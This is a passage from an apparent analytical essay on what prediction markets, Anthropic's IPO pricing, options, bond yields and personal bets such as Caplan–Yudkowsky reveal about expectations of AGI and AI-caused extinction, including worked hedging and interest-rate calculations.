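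Futures provided a rough outside check on Polymarket's prices, which implied an average valuation between about $1.56 and $1.81 trillion. Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)*, a play-money market that follows futures on another exchange, was at $1.739 trillion on the eve of the listing. That is within Polymarket's range, though the prices are about two weeks apart. Lai (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Hypercall launches 24/7 Anthropic-linked options market*, that traders could also buy options on a cryptocurrency platform before the listing.

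Anthropic then raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Options followed on the main US exchanges on 23 November, according to Bulusu's *US venues to roll out Anthropic options* (2026). If the valuation contract settled on the first day's closing price, like a related contract described in Orrery's *The market moved*, the options came too late to be used on it. But an analyst can now use them to check any new contract on what Anthropic's share price will be at a later date.

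A contract on the company's total value is harder to check because that value also depends on the number of shares. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reports an opening price of $111.50 and a value of more than $2 trillion, which implies at least 17.9 billion shares. Bhuiyan's figures imply only 13.4 billion. The larger count may include shares that employees and investors have a right to acquire but don't yet own, or one of the reports may be wrong.

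At the closing price, the company was worth $1.3 trillion on the smaller share count, an outcome Polymarket had priced at 6.5%. On the larger count, it was worth at least $1.74 trillion, which is either within or just above the range Polymarket had priced at 65.5%. For a new contract on a value of $1.75 trillion, the share price would have to reach $131 on the smaller count or $98 on the larger. With options priced as in the example, a three-month contract would be worth about 15 cents on the smaller count and 44 cents on the larger.

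The company's valuation also depends on which share price is used. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares opened 34% above the offer price and closed 17% above it. Using the larger share count, the company was worth roughly $1.5 trillion at the offer price, $2 trillion at the opening and $1.74 trillion at the close.

The listing made contracts on Anthropic's private valuation harder to hedge. One, described in CryptoSlate's *Will Anthropic’s valuation hit __ by December 31?*, pays if a price published by Nasdaq Private Market reaches a given level on any date before the end of 2026. Another, described in Accrue's *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, compares the two companies' private valuations at the end of the year. If Nasdaq Private Market stops publishing the data before then, the last published figures count. A contract could therefore settle on a price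 from before the listing, in which case neither Anthropic's shares nor its options would hedge it.

Even for listed shares, a contract that pays $1 if the price reaches $120 on any date needs a different hedge, because the price can reach $120 and then fall back before the options expire. A seller of the contract can cover the payout by buying 1/120 of a share for 81 cents and selling it for $1 if the price reaches $120, so the contract should be worth at most 81 cents. That ceiling is far above the 23 cents for the closing-price contract. In a standard model of share prices, reaching $120 at some point is roughly twice as likely as closing above it on the final day.

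### What a partial hedge achieves

Share and option prices don't set a ceiling below a dollar on the price of a contract on an AGI announcement. Two futures could have the same price for every listed share on every date, with OpenAI announcing AGI in only one of them. Any portfolio of shares and options would pay the same amount in both, but the contract would pay $1 in one and nothing in the other, so no such portfolio can replicate it.

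A trader can still reduce the risk. Someone who holds No might buy AI shares in the hope that they rise if an announcement makes the No share worthless. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the contract's payoff, *v* the standard deviation of the return on the shares, and *c* the correlation between the two. If the trader holds *h* dollars of shares for each contract, the variance of the combined position is

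*s*² − 2*hcsv* + *h*²*v*²

The variance of the hedged position is smallest when *h* = *c* × *s* ÷ *v*, which leaves a variance of (1 − *c*²)*s*². The standard deviation is then √(1 − *c*²) times its unhedged value.

For a contract with a 13% chance of paying within a year, *s* is 33.6 cents. If the AI shares have a standard deviation of 40% a year and a correlation of 0.5 with the contract, the trader would hedge each No share by buying 42 cents of AI shares. This lowers the risk by only 13%, to 29.1 cents. A cap of 0.5 on the Sharpe ratio would allow the contract's price to differ from its hedged value by 15 cents in either direction instead of 17.

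Besides narrowing the range, the hedge lowers its middle, and this second effect is larger. If AI shares return 10% a year more than a safe deposit, the 42 cents of shares earn about 4 cents extra. Traders who can earn that extra return by taking the same risk through AI shares won't pay the full 13 cents for a Yes share, so the middle of the range drops to about 9 cents.

The table shows how much better the shares would have to do with an announcement than without one to produce each correlation.

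| Correlation | Extra return on the shares with an announcement | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 points | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 36 points | 5% |
| 0.5 | 59 points | 13% |
| 0.7 | 83 points | 29% |
| 0.9 | 107 points | 56% |

The correlations in the last two rows are probably too high to achieve. If share returns follow a bell curve, their correlation with an event that has a 13% chance cannot exceed 0.63, even if the announcement comes in exactly the 13% of cases in which the shares do best. This is because the shares still rise and fall in the other 87% of cases, when the contract always pays nothing. A higher correlation would require AGI announcements to be one of the main reasons the shares move.

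Call options on AI shares that pay only after a very large price rise could track an AGI contract more closely than the shares themselves. But such a rise could have many other causes, so the options' price would not set a firm limit on the contract's price.

### Why the correlation is hard to know

Even the sign of the correlation is uncertain. Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to make them. AGI would increase demand for its chips, but it might also design better ones than Nvidia's engineers can. Manufacturers such as TSMC might then gain while Nvidia lost its advantage. Nvidia's stakes in many other AI companies could offset some of the loss.

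Suppose Nvidia's shares were equally likely to double or fall by 80% after an announcement, and had an average return of zero without one. Their average return after an announcement would be 10%, and their correlation with the contract would be only about 0.08. A trader who expected a large move but didn't know its direction could buy both a call and a put (an option that pays if the price falls). The two options together would be a better hedge than the shares, but they would be expensive because investors already expect large moves in AI shares for many reasons.

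AI news can lower share prices. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, examined how shares reacted to publicity about Anthropic's tools for modernizing old business software. Over three trading days around 24 February 2026, eight companies that maintain or replace such software fell 6.4% relative to seven large software and infrastructure firms. Sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies fell 2.6%, although cheaper modernization should reduce their costs. Gong calls the results exploratory. With one event and so few companies, other news about banks that week could explain part of the second result.

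The hedge is also weaker because the contract pays when AGI is announced, whether or not it has been built. If an announcement were made only for publicity, the contract would pay but AI stocks might hardly move. If AI transformed many industries without a qualifying announcement, AI stocks might rise sharply while a trader holding Yes shares lost all the money spent on them.

The available options may expire before the milestone contract resolves. Options on US shares seldom run for more than two or three years, which is long enough to hedge a contract on an announcement before 2027 but not one with a deadline at the end of 2030. A trader could replace expiring options with new ones, but nobody knows today what the new ones will cost. Shares don't expire, so they avoid this problem, but they are a cruder hedge.

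Most importantly, past share prices can show how volatile AI companies' shares are, but not what they would be worth after an undisputed AGI announcement, because there has never been one.

### What share prices did around model releases

Releases of new AI models are the closest substitute with enough past cases to study. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured how US shares respond to growth in AI use. Their data, from January 2024 to April 2026, came from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 language models. They combined weekly growth in the amount of text processed, spending and the number of users into one index, then estimated how each company's shares had moved with it over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for movements in the whole market.

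Each week the study sorted companies by exposure into five groups of about 680. The most exposed group earned 0.60% a week more than the least exposed. To measure how much of this gap came from news about AI, the study examined 29 model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 36 by other developers.

| Period | Average return of high-exposure shares minus low-exposure shares |
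|---|---|
| Release day to five trading days later, 29 leading releases | 1.7% |
| The same, adjusted for six common patterns in share returns | 0.9% |
| All weeks | 0.60% a week |
| Weeks without a leading release | 0.34% a week |
| Weeks without any of the 65 releases | 0.33% a week |

The 1.7% difference is statistically significant at the 1% level, but the adjusted difference of 0.9% is significant only at the 10% level. Judging by weeks without a leading release, about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.7 would have occurred anyway. High-exposure shares also began to outperform before the leading releases. The gap reached about 3.5% from five days before a leading release to ten days after it, compared with about 2% for other developers' releases. Investors may have anticipated some releases, or the shares may have been rising for other reasons.

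These results make it plausible that AI progress raises the prices of high-exposure shares relative to low-exposure ones, and they give a rough size for the effect of an ordinary release. A portfolio that buys the high-exposure group and sells the low-exposure group has an annual standard deviation of about 16%, estimated from its weekly returns. To have a correlation of 0.5 with the 13% contract, the portfolio would have to return 24 percentage points more in a year with an AGI announcement than in a year without one, which is about 14 times the average response to a leading release. If an AGI announcement moved the portfolio only as much as an average leading release, the correlation would be about 0.04, and the hedge would remove less than 0.1% of the risk.

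Multiplying the release effect by a guess at how much more important AGI would be is an unsound way to estimate the true correlation. A better chatbot may help companies that sell advertising or data storage, while AGI might replace some of them. Release returns also depend on how much each model surprised investors, which Borri and colleagues did not measure. A modest reaction could mean the model hardly mattered or that investors had expected it for weeks.

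Most people would also not choose the high-exposure group as AI shares. AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, had the highest average exposure in the S&P 500, and the travel company Expedia was also near the top. The chip makers AMD and ON Semiconductor had some of the most negative exposures, and the average for high-technology companies was close to zero. A trader who bought a typical collection of technology shares would therefore not have had the exposure that Borri and colleagues studied. They also re-estimated every company's exposure each week, so a hedge chosen today might no longer be the right one by the time of an AGI announcement.

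An analyst could instead compare weekly changes in the price of an AGI contract with the returns on AI shares. With 30 weeks of prices, the standard error of the correlation would be about 0.18, too large to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.4. More data would reduce this error, but it wouldn't show how the shares will move on the day AGI is announced. If the hazard rate is constant, nearly all of the contract's risk comes from its jump to a dollar that day.

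## Long-term interest rates as a check on short AGI timelines

Interest rates depend less than share prices on which company wins and who keeps the profits, because they reflect how much people want to save and borrow across the whole economy. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. They define transformative AI as AI that either raises economic growth to about 30% a year or kills everyone, a far bigger event than a company announcing AGI.

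### Why fast growth and extinction both raise rates

People save so that they will have more to spend later. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in ten years has little reason to save, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. If many people saved less and borrowed more, lenders could charge higher interest. Economists summarize this in the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*

- *r* is the real interest rate over some period.
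- *ρ* measures how heavily people discount the future, whether from impatience or because they may not live to see it.
- *g* is the growth rate of consumption.
- *γ* measures how fast an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If *γ* is 1, doubling their consumption halves the value of an extra dollar.

With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1 and growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If growth rises to 30%, the rate rises to 31%.

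The risk of extinction raises interest rates through *ρ*. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone dies next year, and incomes otherwise stay the same. A person who borrows $10 at zero interest would repay only $5 on average, so borrowing is attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%.

The rule treats growth as certain. A later draft, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), includes a version that subtracts ½*γ*² times the variance of growth, because people save more when the future is uncertain. If *γ* is 1 and growth has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this lowers the rate by half a percentage point. News that raises expected growth slightly and uncertainty a lot could therefore reduce interest rates.

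Growth might also fail to make extra money less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues concede that rates might not respond if AI kept creating new products worth buying, or if people cared only about being richer than their neighbors. The risk of extinction would still raise rates in those cases.

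### Evidence from past growth

Most studies of real interest rates subtract an estimate of expected inflation, which is hard to measure, from ordinary bond yields. Chow and colleagues mainly used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the following ten years or more. But the periods overlap, and both yields and growth change slowly, so the graphs contain far fewer independent observations than plotted points.

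The later draft adds professional forecasts from 89 countries. Among inflation-linked bonds, each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a 10-year real rate about 0.6 points higher. In a larger sample, which calculated real rates by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields, the figure was only 0.19, and expected growth explained about 1% of the variation in rates. When Chow and colleagues compared changes in expected growth and real rates instead of their levels, their estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1 and averaged about 0.5.

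The relationship runs in the direction the theory predicts, but it is loose and was measured in economies that mostly grow by a few percent a year, so it only weakly supports predictions about 30% growth. The draft was also meant to use patent announcements to test whether growth expectations cause higher rates, but that part was unfinished.

The evidence on the effects of extinction risk is indirect. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both results suggest that people invest less in a future they may not see, but neither measures how an economy-wide risk affects interest rates.

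### The yields and the 30-year conclusion

At the end of 2022, the 30-year and 10-year real rates in the United States were both 1.6%. The 30-year rate had averaged 0.7% over the year. In autumn 2021, Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a yield of −2.4%.

Chow and colleagues compared these yields with a model in which the economy grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. In the model, AI's arrival brings a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year.

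| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The predicted interest rate depends little on whether transformative AI leads to growth or extinction. With a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043, the model predicts a rate of 5.8% if AI is certain to be safe and 6.3% if it is certain to be fatal. Changes in the predicted rate are more useful than its level, because the model predicts 2.8% even without transformative AI, well above the actual 1.6%.

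Real rates in their data had never exceeded 5%. They concluded that market prices were inconsistent with timelines of less than ten years and did not reflect a high chance of transformative AI in the next 30 to 50 years. Their alternative explanation was that markets were badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could profit.

### From a contract price to a bond yield

A similar calculation can test whether AGI contracts and bonds are priced consistently. In June 2026, Kalshi's contract on whether any company would announce AGI before 2030 had a displayed price of 72%. If this is the true probability, and *c* is the chance that an announcement immediately leads to 30% growth or extinction, then the chance of a transformation by the end of 2029 is *π* = 0.72 × *c*.

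If *γ* is 1, a bond's price is proportional to the average value of a dollar on the day it pays. After 26 years of 30% growth, people would be about a thousand times richer and an extra dollar would be worth almost nothing to them. After extinction it would be worth nothing at all. A 30-year bond therefore loses a fraction *π* of its price, which raises its yield by

−ln(1 − *π*) ÷ 30

If *c* is 25%, *π* is 18% and the yield rises by 0.20 ÷ 30, or about 0.7 percentage points.

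The 10-year yield reacts more strongly than the 30-year yield because the loss in a dollar's value is spread over 10 years instead of 30. With fast growth from 2030 to mid-2036, a dollar would keep about a fifth of the value it would have had without AGI.

| Chance that an announcement brings 30% growth (*c*) | Chance of a transformation by 2030 (*π*) | Rise in the 10-year real yield | Rise in the 30-year real yield |
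|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 7% | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |
| 25% | 18% | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 36% | 3.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 100% | 72% | 8.5 points | 4.2 points |

These figures leave out any chance of a transformation after 2029, so a believer in later AGI should expect larger rises.

US real rates have risen this decade, but by much less than the bottom rows require. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reports that many estimates of the natural rate have increased by about one percentage point since 2020. The natural rate is the real short-term rate that investors and economists expect once temporary shocks have passed. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) reports a similar change in surveys. Between 2023 and early 2026, the median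 forecast for productivity growth over ten years rose from 1.3% to 1.8%, and the real rate it implied rose from about 1.0% to 1.7%. In *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (August 2026), Klein judged from the experience of the 1990s that real rates were still lower than a lasting productivity boom would justify.

If AI caused the entire one-point rise, and 10-year yields rose by the same amount, *c* would be about 17%. Someone who accepts the 72% price and thinks *c* is 10% can therefore accept bond prices as they are. With *c* at 50%, the model implies a rise of 3.4 points, so anyone who accepts that value and the 72% price must conclude that bonds are mispriced or that the model is wrong.

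When the contract and the bonds disagree, the first assumption to doubt is that an announcement of AGI would lead to fast growth. An error in the contract price matters much less. With *c* at 50%, the predicted rise in interest rates would be 2.7 points if the true chance of an announcement were 60% and 3.8 points if it were 80%, instead of 3.4. But *c* could be almost anything, because no market prices it and a company can announce AGI for publicity.

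The amount of growth matters just as much. If AGI raised growth to 5% instead of 30%, the 10-year yield would rise by only 1.4 points even if every announcement had that effect. Low yields are therefore good evidence against the belief that AGI is near and will transform the economy immediately, but much weaker evidence against the belief that AGI is near.

### Whether investors would act on short timelines

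An investor who expects transformative AI soon has little reason to bet on higher interest rates. She could borrow long-term bonds, sell them and buy them back more cheaply after rates rise. But if AI arrives first, she will be dead or so rich that the profit hardly matters to her. The bet benefits her only if other investors come to share her view while money is still useful.

Chow and colleagues reply that someone who thinks interest rates are too low can benefit without waiting for the market to agree, by borrowing now and spending the money on herself or on charity. That is sensible for one person, but her spending would not noticeably change the world's supply of savings. Tens of millions of people might have to save less to move interest rates.

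Most investors who set bond prices also don't seem to hold such views. Those who do expect AGI soon tend to prefer AI shares, which could pay off in futures where AGI arrives and property rights survive. Investment spending gives a more optimistic signal than bonds. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and should spend about twice as much in 2026. The companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Their managers may expect much faster growth than the average owner of a government bond does.

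Chow and colleagues defend markets by pointing out that investors can spot important facts early. After the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, the share price of lithium producers rose 461%, although the government had not revealed that the bombs used lithium. But those investors could spend their profits in a normal economy, and a few well-informed buyers can move a small company's shares far more easily than the market for US government debt.

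Chow and colleagues calculated that a rise in rates of three percentage points would cut the value of privately held Treasury bonds, then about $17 trillion, by about $2 trillion. They argue that sharp investors would be unlikely to overlook an error that large. But an error that large is also far too big for a few funds with short timelines to correct, and those funds might have to survive years of losses before rates rose. When real rates fall by one percentage point, a portfolio of long inflation-linked bonds gains about 20%, and anyone betting against it loses as much.

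A bet against long-term bonds might succeed for reasons unrelated to AI. During 2022, the 30-year real rate rose from −0.4% to 1.6%, so anyone who had bet against those bonds would have made roughly 40%. Chow and colleagues themselves attribute the rise mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

They expect the prospect of 30% growth to outweigh all such influences. That is probably right for the bottom rows of the table, where the predicted rises are several points, but it doesn't help with the top rows. Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in four estimates of the natural rate during the three days around each piece of fiscal news, AI news and Federal Reserve policy. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the increase since 2020. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI news, and also fell slightly around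 Federal Reserve meetings. Since most of a one-point rise remains unexplained, an AI effect of a few tenths of a point could easily go unnoticed.

### Competition for future AI labor

Under the Ramsey rule, people who expect AI to make them rich save less. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) considers a reason to save more. When AI replaces workers, their wages go to whoever controls the AI. If wealthier households will control more of it, each household wants to save more so that it is richer than the others when AI arrives.

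In Maresca's model, a household can gain a larger share of AI labor only by owning capital such as machines and buildings, not by lending money. Lenders therefore demand a high interest rate to make up for the future share they give up. Since all households start with the same wealth and save equally, none gains a larger share than the others, and they all consume less than they would like.

The table gives interest rates in the first year after households start to expect transformative AI. The timelines come from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and from Metaculus.

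| | No competition | AI labor shared in proportion to wealth |
|---|---|---|
| One-year rate, Cotra's timeline | 3.1% | 9.9% |
| One-year rate, Metaculus timeline | 3.1% | 16.3% |
| 30-year rate, Cotra's timeline | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| 30-year rate, Metaculus timeline | 5.7% | 12.5% |

If this mechanism is realistic, low yields are even stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon. The mechanism also changes which bonds are most informative, because the one-year rate hardly reacts to AI without competition but at least triples with it.

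However, the predicted behavior is hard to believe. Households in the model begin by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces, and Maresca calls these savings rates extreme. Lower savings would probably mean a smaller effect on interest rates. The newsletter Blockworks describes a newer paper in which rates could fall sharply as people rush to save. It quotes the paper's claim that it and the one with the 16% forecast "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". Because that range is so wide, an analyst has to choose a model before inferring a timeline from yields.

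### What bond yields did around model releases

Researchers can also look at how yields change when news about AI arrives, rather than predict their level. The first version of *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined US bond yields around model releases by five AI companies in 2023 and 2024. Andrews and Farboodi compared yields 15 trading days before each release with yields 15 days after it, because some people learn about new models early. To see whether chance could explain the results, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates.

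Long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average, and for bonds of 10 years or more, random dates produced changes that extreme less than 4% of the time. The typical size of the movements was not unusual, but they tended to be downward. One would expect yields to rise if better AI made investors anticipate faster growth or extinction.

The July 2026 version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. It judges whether each release was good news about progress by checking if the Metaculus median date for general AI moved earlier or later afterward. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier, and did not change by a statistically significant amount around the other 13.

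The results are less robust over longer windows. Using all 30 releases, the fall is significant at the 5% level with 15 days on each side, after a correction for testing many bonds, but not with 30 days on each side. The 30-day windows also overlap heavily, because thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, more than twice the number of trading days in the whole period. This makes it hard to separate one release from the next or from other news.

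In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) added open models, whose weights anyone can download and which the first study had mostly left out. His sample has 24 closed releases and 23 open ones.

| Releases | Change in the 30-year Treasury yield, 15 days before to 15 days after |
|---|---|
| Closed models | Fall of 0.13–0.18 points |
| Open models | Rise of 0.11–0.15 points |
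| All models together | Close to zero |

The fall in yields around closed releases is more reliable than the rise around open releases, which was hard to distinguish from the general trend in some of Björkegren's tests. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no clear difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later.

### Competing explanations for the falls

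In a simple model where everyone shares the same prospects, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or see a lower chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance. Bond prices can't be used to tell the two apart, since a dollar becomes worthless in both. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that, if growth expectations stayed the same, the average release in their first sample lowered the yearly chance investors assigned to such an outcome by 0.13 percentage points. Their newer estimate is 0.10 percentage points.

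Björkegren shows why this reading is hard to accept. Across all the releases in the first study, the effect would have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points and the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 3 percentage points. For the chance to fall that far, investors would have had to start by putting it at 3% a year or more, which is about 60% over 30 years. That contradicts the claim that bond markets had hardly considered transformative AI. The falls that Christensen and Rudebusch found in their three-day windows add up to far less, which suggests that the longer windows pick up unrelated news.

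Yields could also fall if the gains from AI go to shareholders while the households that buy safe bonds expect to become poorer, because those households would save more. Andrews and Farboodi attribute this argument to a later paper by Maresca. Wealthy people who gain from AI may also save much of the money and buy safe bonds with it. In either case, yields could fall even if investors expected the economy as a whole to grow faster. This might help explain Björkegren's result, since open models could spread the gains more widely, but he doesn't test that.

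A third explanation is that faster growth makes government debt safer, because it raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. Kung and Paron, writing with Hanno Lustig in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt. If markets fully priced this in, ordinary Treasury yields would fall by about 0.7 points. At that rate, the 0.09-point fall they report around 17 releases would require growth expectations to rise by little more than 0.01 points. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change around releases in the cost of insuring against a US government default, which should fall if investors think the debt has become safer.

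If the fiscal effect is close to as large as Kung and Paron estimate, the top rows of the contract-and-bond table could have the wrong sign. A modest boost to growth would then lower Treasury yields by improving public finances, whereas the Ramsey rule predicts a small rise. Only a very large jump in expected growth, or a real fear of extinction, would clearly raise yields.

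## The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet and other payoffs that cannot be collected

A bet on whether AI kills everyone can take the form of a loan between two people, whereas bond yields depend on the saving decisions of millions. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030.

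Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, he wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. He also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under their own control, although he could not collect in that case.

An ordinary bet, in which the loser pays afterwards, would be useless to Yudkowsky, because if he were right, nobody would be left to pay him and he couldn't spend the money. Caplan therefore paid him $100 up front, which he could use while the world still existed.

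### A loan and a forecast in one

Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of 2^(1/13) − 1, or about 5.5% a year after inflation. Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level.

A lender content with 2% a year needs an average repayment of $100 × 1.02^13 = $129. If *p* is the chance of extinction, the average repayment is (1 − *p*) × $200, which equals $129 when *p* is 35%. The break-even point depends heavily on the return the lender wants:

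| Real return the lender wants | Break-even chance of extinction by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

A borrower who discounts the future at the same rate as the lender has the same break-even point, but gains when the chance of extinction is above it. At a 2% discount rate, the deal suits both sides if the lender puts that chance below 35% and the borrower puts it above 35%. An observer who doesn't know their discount rates learns much less from the deal.

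Even this calculation assumes that the lender would otherwise spend the $100 now. If he would otherwise save it at 2%, extinction would wipe out the savings too. In a world that survives, the bet pays him $200 and saving would leave him with $129, so the bet is better unless extinction is certain. Caplan made a similar point when he wrote that he would have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause.

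The same is true of the borrower. Anyone who can borrow from a bank at a real rate below 5.5% gets a better deal there than from the bet, however likely extinction is, because neither debt would be repaid if the world ended. The economist Scott Sumner raised this in the comments by asking whether he would have to pay back his mortgage in that case.

The lender must also consider whether the borrower will pay. For a lender who could earn 2% elsewhere, a 10% chance that Yudkowsky forgets or refuses to pay would lower the break-even probability of the world ending from 35% to 28%. One commenter thought this risk mattered more to the bet than interest rates or the chance of the world ending.

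Yudkowsky's motive also suggests that it would be a mistake to read the bet as a 35% forecast. He explained in the comments that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of human survival. He added that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the date.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet, this one with Greg Colbourn, an investor who fears extinction from AI. Caplan paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date in 2030. That is a real return of more than 19% a year over less than four years. A lender who could earn a real 2% a year elsewhere would break even if the probability of extinction by that date were about 46%. The yearly extinction risk at which this lender breaks even rose from 3% in the first bet to 14% in the second,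 entirely because the second bet copied the two-for-one repayment of the first over a shorter loan.

### Contracts that pay when nobody can collect

A Yes share on extinction is worthless to a trader who holds it to the end, because she loses the purchase price if extinction doesn't happen and can't spend the payout if it does.

The No side is just as uninformative. Suppose a contract on extinction has three years left and pays no interest, and traders could earn 4% a year in a bank. A No share is worth 89 cents both to someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction and to someone who sees a 90% chance, because extinction would destroy the bank deposit as well. The Yes price could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 11 cents, whatever either of them believes.

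People might still buy Yes shares to resell them if others become more worried, or to express an opinion. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* compares Manifold's extinction markets to opinion polls for this reason. A reply to Kendiukhov in *AI doom markets* calls such markets polls weighted by mana, Manifold's play money. They are harder to interpret than ordinary polls because a few users with large balances can outweigh everyone else.

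Contracts on AGI itself have the same problem if AGI might cause extinction. The two traders in the table have very different beliefs but would pay the same prices, ignoring interest.

| Outcome by the deadline | Trader A's belief | Trader B's belief | Price either would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 60% | 30% | 67¢ |
| AGI, and humanity survives | 30% | 15% | 33¢ |
| AGI, and humanity dies out | 10% | 55% | 0¢ |

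Both traders think the chance of AGI is one in three if humanity survives. A contract that pays on AGI, whatever follows, is therefore worth 33 cents to each of them, although A puts the chance of AGI at 40% and B at 70%. No combination of these contracts can reveal the chance of extinction, because they all pay out when only survivors can use the money. Trades of money now for money later can reveal something about that chance, but their terms also depend on how impatient people are and what else they could do with the money.

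### When a good future makes money less useful

AGI could also make the winner of a bet too rich to care much about the payout. Suppose a trader sees a 40% chance of AGI. This includes a 20% chance that life stays much the same, a 10% chance of abundance in which a dollar is worth a tenth as much to her, and a 10% chance of extinction.

| What she takes into account | Most she would pay for a contract on AGI |
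|---|---|
| Neither effect | 40¢ |
| Abundance only | 34¢ |
| Extinction only | 33¢ |
| Both | 26¢ |

The prospects of abundance and extinction lower the price by similar amounts, but a larger prize can make up only for abundance. If a trader values money a tenth as much in the abundant future, ten dollars paid then would be worth as much to her as one dollar today, but no sum would be worth anything after extinction. Reputation would also still matter in an abundant future, so a forecaster who cares about her record still has a reason to be accurate.

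Borrowing doesn't distinguish people who expect extinction from people who expect enormous wealth, because both have a reason to want money now. A reader of *Betting on AI risk*, an essay on how to act on fears of catastrophe, recommends that anyone who expects either outcome take out large loans.

A single bet can pay out in two futures that change the value of money in opposite directions. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's wager with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI has changed the world economy dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. One winning condition is that inflation-adjusted world output reaches at least four times an earlier level. If incomes also quadrupled and a dollar became worth a quarter as much to him, the prize would feel like $1,250 does today. After an economic collapse,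 $5,000 might be worth far more to him than it is now. The stakes alone therefore don't show how likely he thinks either outcome is.

### Scores that nobody will be around to lose

Unpaid forecasts have a similar flaw. A Metaculus user once suggested, half in jest, that the best strategy for a question on human extinction by 2100 is to forecast the lowest possible probability. The forecaster earns the most points if humanity survives, and no one will be left to score the forecast if it doesn't. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a forum post about Metaculus forecasts, includes a debate on whether forecasters follow this strategy.

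Forecasters have little incentive to understate the risk of extinction when they believe it is low. If humanity survives, the Brier score gives an honest 10% forecast a penalty of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for an honest 50% forecast and zero for a forecast of 0%.

More generally, let *p* be a forecaster's belief and *s* the chance that the event, if it happens, leaves both her and the site around for scoring. Her best expected score comes from reporting

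*ps* ÷ (*ps* + 1 − *p*)

A person who thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening, and that she would have a 10% chance of surviving it, should report 9%. A trader who also puts the event at 50% would pay 9 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens, provided a dollar were worth a tenth as much to her after the event.

One commenter replied that Metaculus points in 2100 can't motivate anyone today. He estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a user would still be alive, that Metaculus would still exist and that the user would still care. His argument is good for 2100 but weaker for a question that closes in 2030.

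The forecasts suggest that most people don't follow the strategy. In September 2023, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 at 6.16%, and the chance of near extinction (a loss of at least 95%) at 3.39%. If everyone had been maximizing points, the second figure would have been close to zero. The two figures also pass the logical check that near extinction cannot be more likely than catastrophe. Some forecasters may still have lowered their answers, and different people answered the two questions, so the ratio between the figures is only a rough guide.

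### Payment in advance

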